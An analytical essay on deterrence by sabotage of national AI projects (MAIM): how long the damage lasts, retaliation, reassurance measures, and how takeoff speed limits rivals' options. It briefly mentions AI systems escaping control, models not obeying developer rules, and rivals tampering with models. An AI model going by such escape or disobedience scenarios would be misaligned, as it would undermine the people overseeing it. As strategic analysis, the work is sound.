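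Nobody in this debate gives a detailed estimate of how much protecting against sabotage would slow the leader, but even a modest slowdown would matter. Suppose the leader's compute would normally multiply by 2.5 each year, and protecting it reduces this to 2. After two years, the leader would have four times its original compute instead of 6.25 times, putting it about six months behind schedule. That delay is roughly as long as the current American lead over China in AI models, although a delay in compute does not translate exactly into a delay in capabilities.

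Whether the leader would protect its projects depends on how long it expects the race to last. A leader that expected superintelligence within a year would lose too much by moving its data centres underground. One that expected a ten-year race could build better-protected sites as it replaced old ones. The vulnerability that MAIM depends on is therefore more likely to last through a short race than a long one.

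### How long the damage would last

Sabotage can destroy chips and buildings, but it is much less likely to destroy what a developer has learned. Copies of a model's weights may survive elsewhere, and the researchers still know which methods worked. Developers also monitor large training runs closely. Abecassis expects them to notice most interference before a run finishes, though perhaps not immediately, and go back to an earlier saved version.

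The leader could also replace its chips quickly if its supply was growing fast. If its compute would otherwise grow to 2.5 times its current total in a year, it would install one and a half times that total during the year. If an attack destroyed half of its chips but new ones kept arriving on schedule, it would return to its original total in about five months. If the attack destroyed 90 percent, recovery would take a little over eight months. These times are probably too short, because new chips need buildings and electricity, which the attack might also have destroyed. Recovery would take much longer if the rival attacked again or interrupted the supply of chips.

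If sabotage destroyed some of the leader's chips, the leader could move surviving chips from serving customers to research, as it could if suppliers cut it off. If it lost half of all its chips but doubled the share used for research, it would have as much research compute as before. This would hurt its customers and its economy, but it might hardly slow its bid for dominance.

War games weakly support this picture. Abecassis took part in the exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any game, though he warns that he had seen only a limited number.

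Some interference could do longer-lasting damage. According to Delaney's IAPS review, a rival might tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the leading state afraid to trust it in war. The leader would then gain less military power from its superintelligence than it expected. This would matter most for tasks such as finding an enemy's nuclear weapons, where a single hidden fault could be disastrous.

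A rival could steal a model instead of disabling it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM says theft is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The leader couldn't undo the theft, whereas it could rebuild a damaged data centre. However, the rival would need enough compute to make good use of the model, and the leader could regain its advantage by developing a better one and guarding it more carefully.

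### Whether a rival would take the risk

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made an early case against MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr has since restated their main objections. They think the threat is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

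The number of targets depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker might have to disable hundreds of sites to stop a whole country's AI industry, but only a few to interrupt the project that seems closest to superintelligence, particularly if developers keep building larger campuses. Delaney notes that compute is still highly centralised and therefore relatively easy to sabotage. But the leader could move the project to other data centres after the first attack, and the list of targets would grow. So Rehman and colleagues' objection is much stronger against a plan to keep the leader from ever reaching superintelligence than against a plan to delay the leader once.

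A rival could start with cyberattacks instead of physical strikes, but Wildeford and Delaney warn that the leader might deter those too. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can work. If that threat deters attacks on American infrastructure, it might also deter the cyberattacks on MAIM's escalation ladder.

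CSIS wants the United States to extend this protection by declaring that it will treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the country. It suggests leaving unclear which companies count, because the uncertainty would protect more of them. Both sides can therefore use ambiguity. A leading state might hold back because it doesn't know what would provoke sabotage, and uncertainty about what would provoke retaliation might deter its rival from sabotaging it. It is not clear which side would benefit more.

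Sabotage would also hurt some countries more than others. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents of AI compute and China about 2 million. If each destroyed 500,000 of the other's, the United States would lose about 4 percent of its total and China 25 percent. China would need nearly seven months of Huawei's estimated 2026 output to replace the loss. An exchange of attacks could therefore leave China further behind, unless it hit the particular American project it feared. A country with fewer and more concentrated data centres has more to lose from such an exchange, though it may also have more reason to start one.

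This does not apply to a nuclear power with hardly any AI industry. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Current norms also discourage attacks, because governments treat training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre in peacetime as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change. Delaney thinks a war over Taiwan could change them, since attacks on American data centres would seem less extraordinary if the United States and China were already fighting. A threat that was not credible in peacetime might then quickly become credible.

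A rival that did believe in the danger might act too soon. Arnold describes how each side could conclude that the other was about to attack its projects and decide to attack first. Rehman and colleagues make a similar prediction and call the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A rival could also wait too long, because a leader that had already reached superintelligence might be able to prevent an attack. A faster takeoff would leave the rival less time to decide. Whatever the takeoff speed, weak evidence makes both mistakes more likely.

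### Why the leader might change course

Even a believable threat may not persuade the leading state to stop. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that halting an AI programme leaves a country essentially as badly off as a successful attack would, because it loses the programme either way. If so, the leading state may as well continue and hope that sabotage fails.

The objection leaves out some downsides of continuing, such as the money the leading state would waste on a ruined project and the danger that sabotage would lead to war. Abecassis adds that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter them even if the gamble looked worthwhile on average. But he thinks fear or ambition could make governments take risks they would normally avoid, especially if they believed their rival was about to win.

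Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader does not have to choose between racing and stopping. If rivals reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the leader can continue with safer methods.

Suppose a recursion is worth 100 to the leader if nobody interferes, and a slower method that rivals would tolerate is worth 40. The leader would give up the recursion if it thought sabotage had more than a 60 percent chance of success. If the only alternative were to stop and get nothing, the leader would continue even if sabotage had a 90 percent chance of success, because the recursion would still have an expected value of 10. Giving the leader an acceptable alternative can therefore make a fairly unreliable threat effective.

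This works only if rivals can tell the two methods apart. If they would mistakenly sabotage the slower method half the time, that method would be worth only 20 to the leader, and rivals would need an 80 percent chance of stopping a recursion to deter the leader from attempting one. The slower method must also not lead to dominance by itself, or the threat would change only how the leader reached dominance and how long it took.

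Rehman and colleagues are probably right that the threat of sabotage would not make a determined leader abandon advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja's more modest claim, that the threat could steer the leader away from the riskiest work, is more plausible, but that outcome would be less useful to rivals that fear American dominance more than they fear an accident.

### How likely the conditions are to hold together

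In his IAPS review, Delaney combines many of these considerations into three premises and gives his own probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. | 70% | 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months. | 60% | 42% |
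| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. | 60% | 25% |

He thinks the United States might back down because its voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. American leaders could also present the decision as a response to their own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than giving in to a threat. China would probably have to limit its own AI too, since the United States would be unlikely to accept sabotage from a country that was still racing. But China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so American leaders might mistakenly think it was bluffing. Hawkish officials might also see any concession as weakness.

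Delaney's calculation does not depend on his description of the premises as largely independent, because each probability already takes the earlier premises as given. A more serious problem is that he presents the final figure, 25 percent, as the chance that these dynamics would slow AI development by at least six months. His second premise already includes a delay of that length, so his own numbers imply at least a 42 percent chance of one. The 25 percent figure better describes the chance that China's sabotage both delays the United States and persuades it to give up the race.

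Delaney's three probabilities also leave out the outcome that supporters of MAIM want most, in which the United States expects sabotage and never tries to build superintelligence alone. China would then have no reason to attack, so the second premise would be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney recognises that this could happen, and if it were counted, the total chance that MAIM restrains the United States should be higher than 25 percent.

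The figures are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. Raising each probability by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence might put the first premise well below 70 percent. Someone who accepts Rehman and colleagues' view of how hard the attacks would be might also give the second premise a much lower probability.

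For the ceiling claim to hold, the United States would also have to keep holding back. Delaney treats this as a separate question and thinks the answer depends heavily on verification, since either country might secretly try to build superintelligence while the other waited. Suppose the chance of such an attempt succeeding were 10 percent a year. An arrangement between the two countries would then have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years, and Delaney's 25 percent would fall to about 9 percent. If good verification reduced the yearly risk to 2 percent, the arrangement's chance of lasting ten years would be about 82 percent, and the combined figure would be about 20 percent.

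## How a leader could avert attacks on its AI projects

A leader that expects sabotage can try to avert it instead of accepting the risk or backing down. Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection sorts the leader's options into three strategies: protecting its projects so that attacks fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals so that they see less need to attack. Mueller sees no reason for deterrence to work less well for AI than for other disputes, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. If one of these strategies works, rivals can no longer rely on sabotage to limit the leader.

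### Making attacks fail

An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves, or the people who build or finance them. Mueller suggests intercepting attacks, hiding targets, hardening them, and keeping spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. The leader must pay for most of this before any attack, and may gain little if weak points remain. American companies own most of the infrastructure and may resist measures that slow them down. The leader could also strike first at its rival's means of attack, but that might start the war it wants to avoid.

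Protecting a project deters attacks that would bring the attacker large losses much better than attacks that would bring small ones. Suppose a rival values stopping a project at 100. If a missile strike would bring the rival losses of 50, including the danger of war, the leader can make the strike not worth trying by cutting its chance of success below 50 percent. A cyberattack that would bring losses of only 1 would still be worth trying at any chance above 1 percent.

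Frelinger and Mueller build a national strategy, AGI Rideout, around resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), they argue that it is dangerous to expect a single winner to dominate the world, because governments then act on fears about the future and easily misunderstand each other.

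The plan to counter AI-enabled weapons could help a rival as much as the leader. A country that could withstand the leader's weapons would lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to attack. If China adopted its own rideout strategy, a form of internal balancing, it might limit American power without sabotage.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines resilience with pledges of restraint, better intelligence about other countries' AI, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal, defend and harden its AI infrastructure, and to prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control. He considers these dangers more likely than a sudden grab for world power. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some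 fields than in others, and thinks many of its advantages will take years to become usable.

Both strategies draw on the Cold War idea of a secure second strike. A surviving missile only lets its owner retaliate, but a surviving data centre lets its owner keep improving its AI. If the leader and its rival protected their AI projects equally well, the leader would keep its lead and might extend it.

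### When hardening looks like a bid for dominance

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes the opposite policy, an agreement not to fortify AI projects, because rivals might attack before the leader finished its defences. Which policy is right depends largely on what the rival already suspects.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it. By attacking, the rival would lose 30 and have an 80 percent chance of stopping the leader for good, but the leader is building defences that will cut this chance to 20 percent. Without the defences, the rival would do best to wait and attack only if it saw the leader begin a bid for dominance. Once the defences are complete, an attack is no longer worth making even then, because the rival's expected loss would be 110 if it attacked and 100 if it didn't. The rival therefore does better to attack now if it thinks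 the chance of a bid is above 37.5 percent. If it thinks the chance is lower, it does better to let the leader finish, and after that it has no reason to attack.

The MAIM paper is therefore likely to be right if the rival expects superintelligence soon, doubts that its nuclear deterrent would survive it, and sees the leader rushing to fortify its projects. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller are likely to be right if progress is gradual and the rival does not think it is about to lose. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts currently see the competition this second way. A leader that wants to harden its projects should probably start while suspicion is low and build the protection into new sites, because the same work would look much more threatening in a crisis.

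Some kinds of protection also seem more threatening to a rival than others. A rival can learn little about the leader's ambitions from backup power for a cloud service that runs hospitals and banks, but a hidden research site is alarming because the rival can't tell what happens there. Mueller argues that most protective measures add little offensive power and so should not make a rival feel insecure. This is a good point about the measures, but MAIM's supporters worry about the AI being protected. Mazarr's plan is also hard to carry out consistently because he wants the United States to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while being open about its intentions.

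A leader would also find it difficult to stay vulnerable on purpose. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is very large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. Even if voters allowed the government to try, it could not easily make the industry vulnerable enough to reassure China.

### Threatening to retaliate

Retaliation may look cheaper than protection, because the United States already pays for armed forces designed to fight China, but a threat to respond in kind may be too weak. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept attacks on its own AI projects in return for attacking the leader's, as a chess player trades a rook for a queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than the loss of data centres, and its rivals might doubt that it would carry out the threat.

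The leader could make its threat to retaliate more believable by placing likely targets near cities, since a government could hardly ignore an attack that killed many civilians. This reverses MAIM's advice to build at remote sites, and it would make any attack more dangerous.

The threat of retaliation is weaker against covert sabotage because the leader may not know whom to punish. Suppose the rival gains 20 from sabotage and loses 50 if the leader retaliates. The leader can deter the sabotage only if the rival expects at least a 40 percent chance of retaliation. If the leader can identify the attacker only 30 percent of the time, the threat fails even if it retaliates every time it does. Retaliating on weaker evidence might not help, because the leader would sometimes punish the rival for accidents or another country's attacks, and a rival that expects punishment anyway has less reason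 to hold back.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games in which players acted as American policymakers. In the games, China exploited anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify who was responsible and choose a response in time, partly because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. Each game lasted only two hours, so the games are more useful for illustrating the problem than for measuring it.

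Mueller observes that attacks subtle enough to conceal may do less damage than open ones. A leader that deterred open attacks but not covert ones might therefore suffer repeated delays without losing its lead.

Threats also have less effect on a government that expects disaster if it does nothing. Mueller's example is Japan, which went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate, and the United States could then deter them only by making their future look less bleak.

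### Demonstrating restraint

In February 2026, Patell and Guest examined how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They present this reassurance as a way for the United States to protect itself from a preventive war that would do it great harm even if it won.

In one model, a leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. Spending money on a show of goodwill proves little, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding an attack and would spend it too. A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its word works better, but it has to be at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination.

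Even a sufficient penalty might not reassure a rival that expects American aims to change. In the model, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained leader later turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it would attack once it put this chance above 20 percent.

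Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could begin soon, and they describe the limits of each.

| Measure | How it might reassure rivals | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular talks give rivals fresh evidence of American aims. | Promises cost nothing to make. |
| Rules for AI models | Developers instruct their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. | Models do not always obey, and rivals can't easily rule out secret ones. |
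| Controls in AI chips | The chips block models with especially threatening abilities. | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still produce weapons. |
| Appointments | People with a record of restraint hold important posts. | Their aims may change once they have much more power. |
| Oversight of secret weapons | More members of Congress learn about weapons developed with AI. | The new rules may suggest that such weapons are coming. |
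| Limits on war powers | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike. | Voters may not punish a president who breaks a promise to an adversary. |

The wording of such laws would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI-directed first strike might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

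Patell and Guest also consider three ideas that are more speculative. One is an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. The United States might try to seize them, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

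"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and their sensors would have to be impossible for either side to fool. Under "automatic degradation", an American first strike would trigger a penalty, such as cutting off power to military data centres. A false alarm could cripple a country that had attacked nobody. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

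They conclude that credible restraint would be difficult, though perhaps possible, if rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. Real governments will probably be much less certain. In that case, several imperfect measures together might make a rival just confident enough not to go to war.

### Pledges, shared benefits and inspections

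Mazarr accepts that his proposed pledges not to attack AI projects would not be enough on their own, because the United States and China trust each other too little. A modest precedent for such pledges is the two countries' leaders' agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (cited in RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, 2025).

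China would give up more than the United States under a mutual pledge not to attack AI projects. As the leader, the United States hardly needs such attacks, but they might be China's last means of stopping the United States. China would therefore have good reason to want something in return, such as a share of the benefits of American AI.

Mueller mentions the possibility of joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese companies. Even an international project that excluded China might reassure it somewhat, if American allies in the project could restrain the United States. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time but depend on good behaviour. However, sharing technology would make the rival more capable, which might help it attack.

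Inspections could show whether each side was keeping its promises, but governments first have to know what their own companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model in which each state decides how closely to supervise its AI industry and then repeatedly chooses whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. The model suggests that a state without good domestic oversight can't prove that it is complying, even if it is. RAND recommends starting with registers of computing power, licences, site audits and incident reports.

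Inspections deter cheating much less when AGI seems close, because little time remains to punish a state that is caught. Fear of a catastrophe may still keep a state from the most dangerous work, but it does not deter cheating meant only to get ahead. At that stage, only consequences that continue after AGI arrives might deter such cheating, and RAND advises governments to arrange them well in advance.

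### Which promises would survive overwhelming power

The commitment problem is worst for promises that other countries have to enforce, because a dominant state might no longer need their trade, alliances or good opinion. Patell and Guest think that the United States would still have some reason to keep its promises, since it might prefer prosperity and respect to ruling as a tyrant, but that this would probably not reassure a frightened rival.

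Domestic limits on a US president might last longer, because an AI lead that weakened China would not automatically weaken Congress or the courts. These limits would protect other countries only if Americans cared enough about those countries to enforce them, and if the president did not also use AI to escape domestic control.

A leader's promise to share the benefits of AI is more credible if its rivals hold those benefits themselves. The United States could quickly cut off China's access to American servers, but it would find it harder to take back chips or model weights that China already had.

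Escrow faces a similar difficulty, because assets that seem enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows. Active shields would limit what the leader could do, whatever its intentions, but only until it replaced them with ordinary weapons, which a leader with superintelligence might do quickly.

The promises most likely to last are therefore those that make the leader less able to dominate others or its rivals better able to resist. A leader would also be most reluctant to make these promises. Some weaker promises could still be useful if they only had to last until rivals caught up, but rivals would not catch up if the lead kept growing.

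### What success would mean for the ceiling claim

If protection works, the leader can shield itself from its rivals, contrary to the ceiling claim. If retaliation or reassurance works, rivals may decide that the threat is not worth resisting. Either way, there may be less conflict, but also less to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

Reassurance could succeed completely without preventing AI dominance. Patell and Guest deliberately set aside plans to preserve a balance of power and ask how a state that already had a decisive strategic advantage could show that it would not abuse that advantage. Other countries might live safely under such a state, but they would depend on its choices, because they could not effectively oppose it if it changed its mind.

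An aggressive leader would prefer measures that calm its rivals without restricting what it can do later. Rivals that understand this should insist on stronger terms, such as chips held abroad or limits on the leader's weapons, while they can still threaten its projects. Once its projects were safe from attack, the leader would have much less reason to agree.

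## How takeoff speed changes what rivals can do

Rivals can bargain with a leader over its AI projects, or sabotage them, only while those projects are vulnerable. How long they stay vulnerable depends largely on how fast AI improves. Rivals may have several ways to respond if takeoff lasts years, but may be limited to what they prepared beforehand if it lasts weeks.

### The timing condition

A response to a bid for dominance can work only if

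time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the leader can shield itself.

A rival's time to act runs from the start of another state's bid for dominance until the rival's response has an effect. The wait for that effect can be much longer than the time it takes to order the response.

The leader can shield itself once it can block its rivals' response or do without whatever that response takes away. This could happen well before the leader has superintelligence. An AI that is very good at finding and fixing software flaws but unremarkable at everything else might be enough to protect the leader's networks.

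A rival government can do some of the work of stopping a bid for dominance before the bid begins. If it already has access to the leader's networks and has decided what would justify sabotage, it will need little time to decide and act. It can also place spies early, but they can't report a bid until it starts.

### Which responses fit into which takeoff

Suppose the leader can shield itself only when it reaches superintelligence, and that takeoff lasts five years, twelve months or six weeks. The times in this table are rough, and those for sabotage are assumptions.

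| Response | Time needed | Five years | Twelve months | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building chips until compute is equal | 7 to 15 years | Too late, though the gap may narrow | Too late | Too late |
| An alliance that withholds lithography machines | About 3 to 4 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Catching up through open-weight models | A constant lag of 4 to 8 months | Close behind | Far behind | Not yet started |
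| Prepared sabotage | 7 weeks | In time, but only if repeated | In time | One week late |

**Chips.** If American compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China's would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year to close a sevenfold gap in five years. But China might not need equal compute, since its models are only about half a year behind even though it has far fewer chips. In the two shorter takeoffs, a rival is limited to roughly the chips it already has.

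**Alliances.** An alliance that bans sales of lithography machines might need 33 to 45 months to slow the leader's research. This assumes that governments take a year to notice the danger and agree on the ban, that the ban takes another one to two years to reduce chip deliveries, and that the leader then protects its research for about nine months by taking chips away from customers. Even if Taiwan stopped exporting chips without any negotiation, the leader's research could take up to a year to suffer, so the cutoff would barely matter in a twelve-month takeoff.

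A rival that uses open-weight models to copy the leader is always behind, and the faster the takeoff, the more progress the leader makes during that lag. If the lag is six months and progress is even, the rival is behind by a tenth of a five-year takeoff or half of a twelve-month one. In a six-week takeoff, the leader finishes more than four months before the rival has a model as good as the one the leader started with. If progress speeds up, more of it happens in the last six months, so the rival is further behind when the takeoff ends.

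**Sabotage.** The rival needs four of the seven weeks to notice, two to decide and one to act. Approving the attack in advance could save most of the two weeks, which would be just enough to fit the attack into a six-week takeoff. An unprepared rival that needed nine months to get into the leader's networks would have about a month to spare in a twelve-month takeoff. In a five-year takeoff, the rival has plenty of time, but the leader also has time to disperse its projects and move some of them underground. Prepared sabotage therefore works best in a twelve-month takeoff.

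### Comparing a delay with a lead

Sabotage that arrives in time may only delay the leader. A leader that is six months ahead and loses four is still two months ahead, provided the rival's own work continues undisturbed. Whether two months are enough for dominance depends on how long takeoff lasts.

| Takeoff | Rival's progress when the leader finishes, without sabotage | After four months of disruption |
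|---|---|---|
| Five years | 90% of the way | 97% |
| Twelve months | 50% | 83% |
| Six weeks | Not yet started | Not yet started |

Four months of disruption makes the most difference in the twelve-month takeoff. In the five-year takeoff, the rival was already close. In the six-week takeoff, the remaining two-month lead is longer than the takeoff itself, so the leader reaches superintelligence before its rival's takeoff begins. The rival would have to delay the leader by more than four and a half months to start its own takeoff before the leader finished, and by more than six months to get ahead.

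These percentages assume that progress is even and that takeoff lasts equally long for both sides. A rival with less compute might be slower. If its takeoff lasted 24 months and the leader's lasted 12, a two-month lead at the start would grow to fourteen months by the end. The leader might also retaliate. If it delayed the rival by four months, the two-month starting lead would go back to six.

### How long an intelligence recursion would last

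If a rival needs seven weeks to carry out sabotage it has already prepared, it fails if a recursion produces superintelligence in three weeks and succeeds if the recursion takes three months. Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about which timeline is more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to David Abecassis the view that a recursion could take days to weeks. His essay for MIRI is less specific. He writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. He adds that the step from permitted work to a decisive cyberweapon could be too short for any practical monitoring system to react in time.

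Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. They add that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits with wider safety margins. This is a sensible fallback, but states would have to put it in place before anyone learned how fast a recursion was.

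GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is compatible with both positions. It suggests that automated research could compress years of AI progress into "months or less". Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions more. Diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate would slow this progress. All of these durations are forecasts, because nobody has yet observed fully recursive self-improvement.

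Rivals may also have less time to respond than the recursion lasts, because companies do not announce what their best systems can do. In early November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A rival that judged Anthropic by its public models could have been up to four months out of date. In a twelve-month takeoff, that delay would be a third of the available time.

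AI-assisted defence could further shorten the time rivals have to carry out a cyberattack. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because cyber defence currently relies too much on people. It also cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's argument that new kinds of cyberattack favour the attacker at first, but that continued investment by both sides eventually lets defenders find and close the gaps. The leader would have the best AI for finding and closing them. If it secured its networks a month into a twelve-month takeoff, a cyberattack that took seven weeks would fail, although a missile strike might still succeed.

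### Acting before takeoff begins

A rival that expects a fast takeoff can act before it starts. Its intelligence agencies and cyber units can prepare sabotage years in advance, and a government that thinks it will have no time later can attack early.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader will begin a takeoff, and would lose 100 if the leader then dominated it. Sabotage brings the rival a loss of 10 and, if it comes soon enough, stops the leader 60 percent of the time. Sabotage now gives an expected loss of 10 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 100, or 22. If a takeoff would be slow, the rival can wait and sabotage the leader only once takeoff begins, for an expected loss of 0.3 × (10 + 0.4 × 100), or 15. If a takeoff would be too fast to stop, waiting gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 100, or 30. The rival therefore does better to act now if it thinks a takeoff, should one happen,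 has more than about a 47 percent chance of being too fast to stop.

A faster takeoff shifts more power before the leader can offer anything in return, so a rival has more reason to resist but less time to do so. Both pressures push the rival to decide before takeoff, when the evidence is weakest. In the example, 70 percent of early attacks would hit a leader that was never going to begin a takeoff.

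An early attack also has to do lasting damage. If a rival destroyed a data centre two years before takeoff and the leader rebuilt it in one year, the attack would do little except warn the leader. The earlier example assumes that early sabotage is as effective as late sabotage, so it probably makes an early attack look better than it is.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* concludes instead that a fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, because a weaker state would see that it could do nothing and a stronger one would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival that was about to overtake it. This argument is plausible once the leader is far ahead, but less convincing for the preceding months or years, when a weaker state could still do damage and might expect to lose that ability.

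Rivals can act ahead of a fast takeoff only if they expect one, and according to Mazarr, Chinese experts mostly do not. A government that sees the competition as gradual is unlikely to attack early and would be the least prepared if takeoff turned out to be fast.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, argues that AGI's arrival is less dangerous than the long period before it, in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are. She starts from Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which states that can't distinguish defensive from offensive measures assume the worst and arm themselves, which frightens the others. She thinks similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

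Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help, because governments could use it to predict how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. If rivals' systems gave similar predictions, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other. Governments and companies could keep their own systems and agree only on common ways to test them and report the results. She does not expect a single world body to run such a system.

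The benefit of a shorter period depends on how dangerous each year of it is. If the risk of war were 3 percent a year, the total risk would be about 46 percent over twenty years and 14 percent over five. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 12 percent, the total over five years would be about 47 percent, roughly the same as over twenty years at the lower rate.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's policies all let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but now they often give outside testers only days or weeks. He also expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

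Kreps, by contrast, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so her "faster" race could still last many years. She also assumes that AI development is open enough for governments to follow test results and the scale of training. She recognises that a state which opens up may fall behind one that does not, and hopes that states could increase openness in small, verifiable steps. Her argument therefore barely applies to a takeoff that lasts weeks inside a secretive company. It also concerns war more than dominance, since one government could overtake another even if the two understood each other perfectly.

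### What a slow takeoff leaves open

Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven, and thinks no state would have a single moment when it could impose absolute hegemony. He argues that in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, causes interact in such complex ways that even an enormously intelligent AI would not bring proportionate gains. He also expects superintelligence to require new training methods and more varied computing systems, which would make its arrival even more uneven.

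If Mazarr is right, rivals have time to respond and can stay ahead in some fields while they fall behind in others. But uneven progress would not necessarily help them. AI might become superhuman first at programming and cyber defence, which would protect the leader from sabotage, and then at AI research, which would lengthen its lead even if progress in biology stayed slow. Mazarr accepts that everything could change if there were one profound threshold on the way to superintelligence.

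*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could dominate even if takeoff is gradual. Some people think a gradual takeoff rules this out, because other projects would always be only slightly behind and coalitions would offset the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean roughly that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal 5 to 50 years of industrial progress. An army with the weapons of 1900 would have had a large advantage over one with the weapons of 1850, even though technology had improved gradually in between.

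The comparison works only if copying does not speed up as much as invention. If both became ten times faster, a six-month lag would shrink to less than three weeks, and the leader's advantage would be no larger than before. A leader could prevent the lag from shrinking by keeping its own discoveries secret while buying or copying everyone else's. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the original post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version, so his conclusion is better treated as a possibility than as an established result.

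*AI and the Probability of Conflict* takes the opposite view, that states would remain competitive in a slow takeoff. It draws on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that a race for better weapons is less likely to produce a lasting lead than a race for more weapons, because one breakthrough can change the ranking. The post predicts that the AI race will be mainly about quality. But compute is a quantity that states can accumulate, and the United States already has far more of it than any other country.

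A slow takeoff improves rivals' chances without guaranteeing success. Qin's neighbours had more than a century to stop it and failed. Extra time helps rivals only if they grow faster than the leader, combine against it, or keep sabotaging it.

### How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. GovAI reports that Anthropic's systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents remained below 50 percent but rose quickly between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

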